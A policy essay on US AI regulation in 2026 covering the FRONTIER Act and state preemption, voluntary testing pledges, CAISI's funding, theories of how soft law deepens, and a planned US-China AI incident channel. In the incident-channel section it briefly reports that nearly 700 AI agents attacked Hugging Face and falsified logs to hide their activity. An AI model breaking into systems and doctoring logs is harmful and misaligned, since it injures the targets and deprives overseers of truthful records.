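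Whether the FRONTIER Act would be a step forward depends on what its audits require and which state rules it would override. If Congress required audits everywhere, people in states without an AI law would gain protection. New York could lose its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its financial regulator's power to tighten the rules, unless the federal law kept something equivalent. A weak federal audit combined with broad preemption could leave the country with weaker rules than Illinois has already passed. The September Senate draft, with its federal blocking power, raised a similar problem.

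A developer facing different rules in California, New York and Illinois has a reason to want one national law, much as chemical companies did before the 2016 reform of toxic-substances law. If Congress preempted the state rules and replaced them with only voluntary commitments, developers would no longer have that reason. Supporters of a strong federal law therefore lose some bargaining power if they accept preemption before settling what the law will require of developers.

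Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on November 3, according to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn't Like Stephen Miller?*. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If he vetoed an audit bill and cited the accord as a reason, that would be direct evidence that the pledge was substituting for law. If he signed an audit bill that its sponsors had built on the accord's four layers, that would be equally good evidence that the pledge had helped produce a law.

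### Breadth, depth and legal force

The federal commitments have changed in different ways since 2023.

| Commitment | Companies | What it provides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Most leading Western developers | Cooperation on testing, details to follow | None |
| Agreements of August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Government tests before and after release | None |
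| Agreements of May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Government tests before release | None |
| Framework of August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others attended the briefing | Up to 30 days' government access to covered models | None |
| Accord of September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Controls, outside audits and board oversight, but no government access | None, except possibly through consumer law |

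More companies now take part, most clearly in the testing agreements, which grew from two companies to five. That growth is less impressive when measured from Bletchley, because the companies that joined in May 2026 had already accepted the principle of government testing in 2023. Meta attended the August briefing, and Nolan reports that the companies there agreed to the framework. The accord brought in Meta and Nvidia but not Microsoft. Smaller developers and open-weight models remain largely outside the federal scheme.

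The companies' commitments have deepened on paper, from a general promise to cooperate to a fixed period of access, outside audits and, reportedly, limits on their own use of a model during review. The accord also covers biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking, whereas the June order defines its covered models by hacking ability alone.

The government's ability to test models has not kept up. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It had no permanent head, after one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a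 White House office. Some critics feared this would let politics shape the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

The centre has also stopped publishing its safety reports. In late 2024 it issued joint reports with the British institute on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which let outsiders read what the testers had tried and found. Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what government testing is for if the administration also encourages companies to hire their own evaluators. The accord leaves his question open because it gives the government no part in the audits. An outside firm can examine a company's controls, but the company can limit the firm's access or end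 the arrangement.

These commitments have not increased the government's legal power over companies. There is still no law that specifically requires a company to take a federal test, act on the results or stay in the accord. The one time the government forced a frontier model off the market, it used export controls, a power it had long before any company promised to allow testing.

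## What separates measures that led on from measures that became substitutes

It is too early to know whether US testing of AI models will lead to binding rules, but political scientists have studied when weak agreements become stronger. Their theories and the earlier cases suggest features that anyone can check as soon as companies or governments adopt a measure.

### Easy promises and high compliance

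In the early 1990s a group of scholars observed that countries mostly kept their treaties even though nobody punished those that didn't. They concluded that enforcement mattered little, and they blamed most violations on vague wording, a lack of means or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that the treaties may have been easy to keep. They compared the scholars' reasoning to that of a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes in a district that cut rehearsals than in one that didn't, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

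Countries also choose what to promise. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the number of American and Soviet nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what both sides had planned. Keeping such a promise is weak evidence that they would have kept a harder one.

Downs and colleagues used a tariff example to show that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. Each would gain by cheating while the other kept its word, and the only punishment is for the other side to stop cooperating. A threat to stop for two periods is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to stop permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

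From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged at least three times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and almost all tankers complied. Inspectors can check a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, and a ship with separate tanks has less oily water to dump. The chemical industry's audits did not directly reduce harm in this way.

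The main objection is that agreements can deepen without much enforcement if keeping them becomes cheaper. Downs and colleagues accepted this, writing that new technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They also considered the first Montreal cuts shallow, because most of the reduction in CFC emissions came before countries ratified the protocol. Yet the ozone regime became much stricter. A shallow first step therefore does not prove that a weak regime is entrenched, but advocates of a stricter one would be unwise to count on costs falling.

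### Starting with a few willing members

In 1998 the same three researchers argued that an agreement should start with the countries most willing to cooperate and admit others later. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the reasoning with eleven countries that pollute the same sea, each preferring a different limit on pollution. The countries that join vote on a single limit for all members. If all eleven join, a simple majority chooses the limit that the sixth-strictest country prefers, but if only the five strictest join, they choose the stricter limit that the third-strictest prefers.

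The five founders get a deeper agreement, but the other six keep polluting. The plan depends on those six becoming willing enough over time to join without loosening the limit.

Gilligan objected that the conflict between breadth and depth comes from requiring every member to accept the same limit. If members can have different limits, adding a reluctant country doesn't force the others to loosen theirs. The Montreal Protocol, for example, let developing countries make each cut ten years later. A later paper on trade agreements, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, accepts that the conflict may not exist when countries first set up a regime, but suggests that it could develop as more members join.

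AI safety frameworks avoid the conflict because each company sets its own danger thresholds. If companies had to agree on a common threshold, how many took part would matter. Starting with few companies also has a political advantage. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation mainly when nearly every firm had joined.

### Choosing a first step that makes the next one easier

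Abbott and Snidal viewed weak agreements more favourably, arguing that soft law is easier to agree on, intrudes less on a government's independence, and lets the parties learn about a problem before committing themselves. This is a good reason to begin with soft law when nobody knows which AI tests work. But the parties may still prefer it for the same qualities once they have learned enough to write something stricter.

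In a 2018 article on climate policy in Germany and California, Michael Pahle and colleagues argued that governments should choose early policies that remove the obstacles to stricter ones. These obstacles include high costs, opposition from those who would lose out, weak institutions and the fear that other places will do nothing. Subsidies for solar power, for instance, can lower its price and build up an industry that wants further climate policy.

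An early policy can also create an industry that opposes going further, as happened with HCFCs. Climate policy did become stricter in Germany and California, so those cases can't show how often the same plan fails elsewhere.

Under this theory, supporters of an AI pledge can ask what is preventing the stronger rule and whether the pledge would change that. Voluntary testing can produce better tests and trained staff, which would help if legislators are waiting for proof that compulsory testing is practical. It would help much less if the obstacle is that companies don't want officials to be able to block a release. The 1963 test ban avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests, so the dispute remained.

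### Seven features to check

The table scores seven earlier measures, mostly on features that people could have observed when each measure began. The last row compares each measure's result with the larger goal described in the earlier sections.

| Feature | Test ban, 1963 | Montreal, 1987 | Paris, 2015 | Responsible Care, 1989 | NIST framework, 2014 | Privacy code, 2012 | AI company pledges, 2023–24 |
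|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger goal in writing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Set dates for reviewing or tightening it | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Outsiders can verify it | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Agencies only | No | Partly |
| A body can tighten it | No | Yes | No | Partly | Agencies only | No | No |
| Participants gain if rivals are bound | Partly | Yes | Few | Partly | No | No | Partly |
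| Credible threat of a stronger rule | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No promise against stronger rules | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Full ban signed after 33 years, still not in force | Full CFC phase-out agreed within 3 years | Pledges slightly stronger | Accident rules followed, but toxic-substances reform took until 2016 | Compulsory for federal agencies only | No federal law | Frameworks compulsory in some places, but no US ban on unsafe releases |

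A written goal is a poor predictor of whether a measure will lead to a stronger one or become a substitute for it. Five of the seven measures had such a goal, including the 1963 treaty and the privacy code. Goals are easy to write down, and governments can repeat them for decades without acting on them. A written goal is still worth asking for because it helps outsiders judge the result.

Montreal and Paris both had review dates, so these don't separate successes from failures either. The Montreal reviews led to a vote or consensus that could bind everyone, whereas each country decides alone what to do after a Paris review. A review date seems useful mainly when somebody has the power to act on what the review finds.

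Whether a measure leads to a stronger one also probably depends less on how easily it can be verified than on whether it improves the means of verifying the next promise. Other countries could easily detect a violation of the 1963 treaty, yet it took 33 years to lead to a full ban.

Two factors fit the results better: whether a body could tighten the rules, and whether participants gained when their rivals were bound. Montreal is the only case that clearly had both, and it went furthest. The partial successes also fit fairly well. President Trump could order agencies to use the NIST framework because he had authority over them, and some AI companies supported laws that would also bind their competitors. However, companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, which may explain both the treaty's strength and DuPont's support for it.

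The threat of a stronger rule can lead companies to accept a law they can live with, or to offer a pledge in the hope of removing the threat, as the chemical industry did. Advocates therefore need to know both whether the threat existed when companies signed and whether it will still exist a year later. In the United States, state legislatures kept passing AI bills after the companies had made their promises.

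A measure seems more likely to become a substitute for stronger rules when it comes with a promise not to adopt them. Kennedy assured the generals that underground testing would continue, and Congress denied agencies any new regulatory power when it endorsed NIST's voluntary standards. Both regimes then stayed weak for a long time in the area the promise covered. The absence of such a promise is only weak evidence that a measure will lead to stronger rules, since the Paris Agreement and the privacy code contained none and still disappointed their supporters.

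By these standards, the federal AI measures of 2026 have mixed prospects. The June order disclaims mandatory licensing, and the September accord has no deadline and no body that can tighten it. But the states and some members of Congress are still pressing for mandatory rules, and several signatories have supported laws that bind their rivals.

Seven cases can't prove much about seven features. If each case either succeeded or failed, and a coin toss decided whether it had each feature, there would still be about a 36 percent chance that at least one feature matched the results in six or more cases. The real scores are less reliable than that calculation assumes, because anyone assigning them knows how the cases ended and may treat a "partly" as closer to yes in a success. These cases are also well known, and researchers have probably paid less attention to weak measures that disappeared.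 The features are more useful as questions to ask about a new measure than as a way to calculate its chances.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

One case that was not used to choose the features is an agreement between the United States and China. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, apart from the American use of "super intelligence" for AI. They schedule the next talks for November but give no date for opening the channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

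On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements a week later still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

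Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) noted that China's official news agency reported only a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control.

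The Shenzhen understanding would be broader than the one President Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Biden and Xi affirmed the earlier one publicly, while the new one rests mainly on Bessent's account in a television interview. "Major" operations are also hard to define, and neither government has explained how the other could check that a human made a decision.

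The channel has few of the seven features. The published statements include no larger goal, no way to verify reports and no body that could tighten the terms. The November date was for talks, with no requirement to strengthen anything. The two governments have no legislature above them that could threaten a stricter rule. Both might gain from limits on the other, but Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). On the same trip he said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

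Experts disagree about what the talks should lead to. Chris McGuire, a former US official, wants them to aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue against this. They want technical experts to exchange information about a short list of dangers without bargaining, and would consider red lines only after the two sides had gradually built trust. They point to a 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts, China sent political officials, and the discussion drifted into disputes about politics and trade. A channel that never became a treaty could succeed by their standard but would fall short of McGuire's.

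Even a working alert system would require more than the governments have announced. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff for the purpose. One likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Nearly 700 agents took part in July's attack on Hugging Face, and they falsified logs to hide their activity.

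American law provides only part of what Triolo describes. Developers report incidents to state officials, and California allows 15 days to report most incidents. A warning that reached Beijing two weeks after a cyberattack would do little to prevent retaliation. A federal duty to report within hours would therefore be a good early sign that the channel was leading to stronger rules at home.

Internationally, the first signs that the talks were leading to stronger measures would be a published threshold for alerts, named offices on both sides and a record of the channel being used in a real incident. Exchanging test results would go further than exchanging advice on how to test. The clearest evidence would be a written limit on what either country may build or deploy, with some means of checking it, if negotiators traced that limit back to these talks. The channel would have become a substitute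 if officials cited it as a reason to refuse to negotiate such a limit.

Similar channels give some reason for caution. The United States and China signed an agreement in 1998 to hold regular talks on avoiding accidents at sea. The talks stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and didn't resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. They now take place twice a year and include a review of how both sides follow a code for encounters at sea. But the channel was closed for 20 months when relations were bad and the risk of a misunderstanding was probably higher, and an AI channel would have to stay open at such times to be worth much.

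A hotline can also come before a treaty without causing it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs on June 20, 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for five years, and the Cuban missile crisis had given them a strong reason to want both agreements.

### Whether a slow route would be fast enough

The ozone treaty tightened faster than the other older regimes, but it took 33 months to go from a 50 percent cut to an agreement on a complete phase-out. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. A regime that began then and tightened as quickly as the ozone treaty would still have been at its first stage in April 2026, 31 months later. By that time, Anthropic had a model so capable of finding software flaws that it decided not to release it to the public.

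Some legislators think there is no time for partial measures. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November 2026 that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". If AI could cause a catastrophe before the second or third round of rules, strict rules in those rounds could come too late.

Supporters of partial measures can reply that AI rules have moved faster than most of the older regimes. California made safety frameworks compulsory 26 months after the first White House pledges, and Illinois required outside audits ten months after that. Governments can also react quickly to a new danger. President Trump signed his order on testing eight weeks after Anthropic announced what its model could do. But these steps were relatively easy, because the laws mostly required what leading companies already did and the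 order was voluntary. Their speed is therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to enact a power to block releases.

Demanding the full measure may not be faster than working through partial steps. Suppose partial steps reliably achieve the larger goal in six years, while campaigning only for the full measure has a one in five chance of achieving it in two years and otherwise takes twelve. The direct campaign is slower on average, at ten years, but the better approach depends on when the danger arrives. If it arrives in eight years, the partial steps are better because they will be in time. If it arrives in four, they will be too late, while the direct campaign has a 20 percent chance of being in time.

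The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two people can agree about how politics works and still disagree about whether to support a pledge. Someone who expects dangerous AI very soon may rationally prefer a long shot at a stronger measure. That person should also count any protection the partial measure gives in the meantime, since a government tester might find a serious flaw in its first year.

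An accident could change the timetable for both strategies. Legislators often act quickly after a disaster and use whatever material is available, as Congress did with the EPA's list of chemicals after Bhopal. Working tests and experienced staff could help them write a better AI law faster. But legislators in a hurry might also copy the companies' weak text if they had no other. Advocates of stronger rules could reduce that risk by drafting a strict bill in advance.

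Another way to gain time is to write rules that can tighten without a new law. Karnofsky's if-then commitments do this in theory. Governments could write similar commitments into a statute, or let a regulator adjust the requirements, as New York has done. But legislators and companies can foresee that such powers might lead to stricter requirements, so a bill that contains them is harder to pass. The US Chamber of Commerce fought the 2012 cybersecurity bill for a similar reason.
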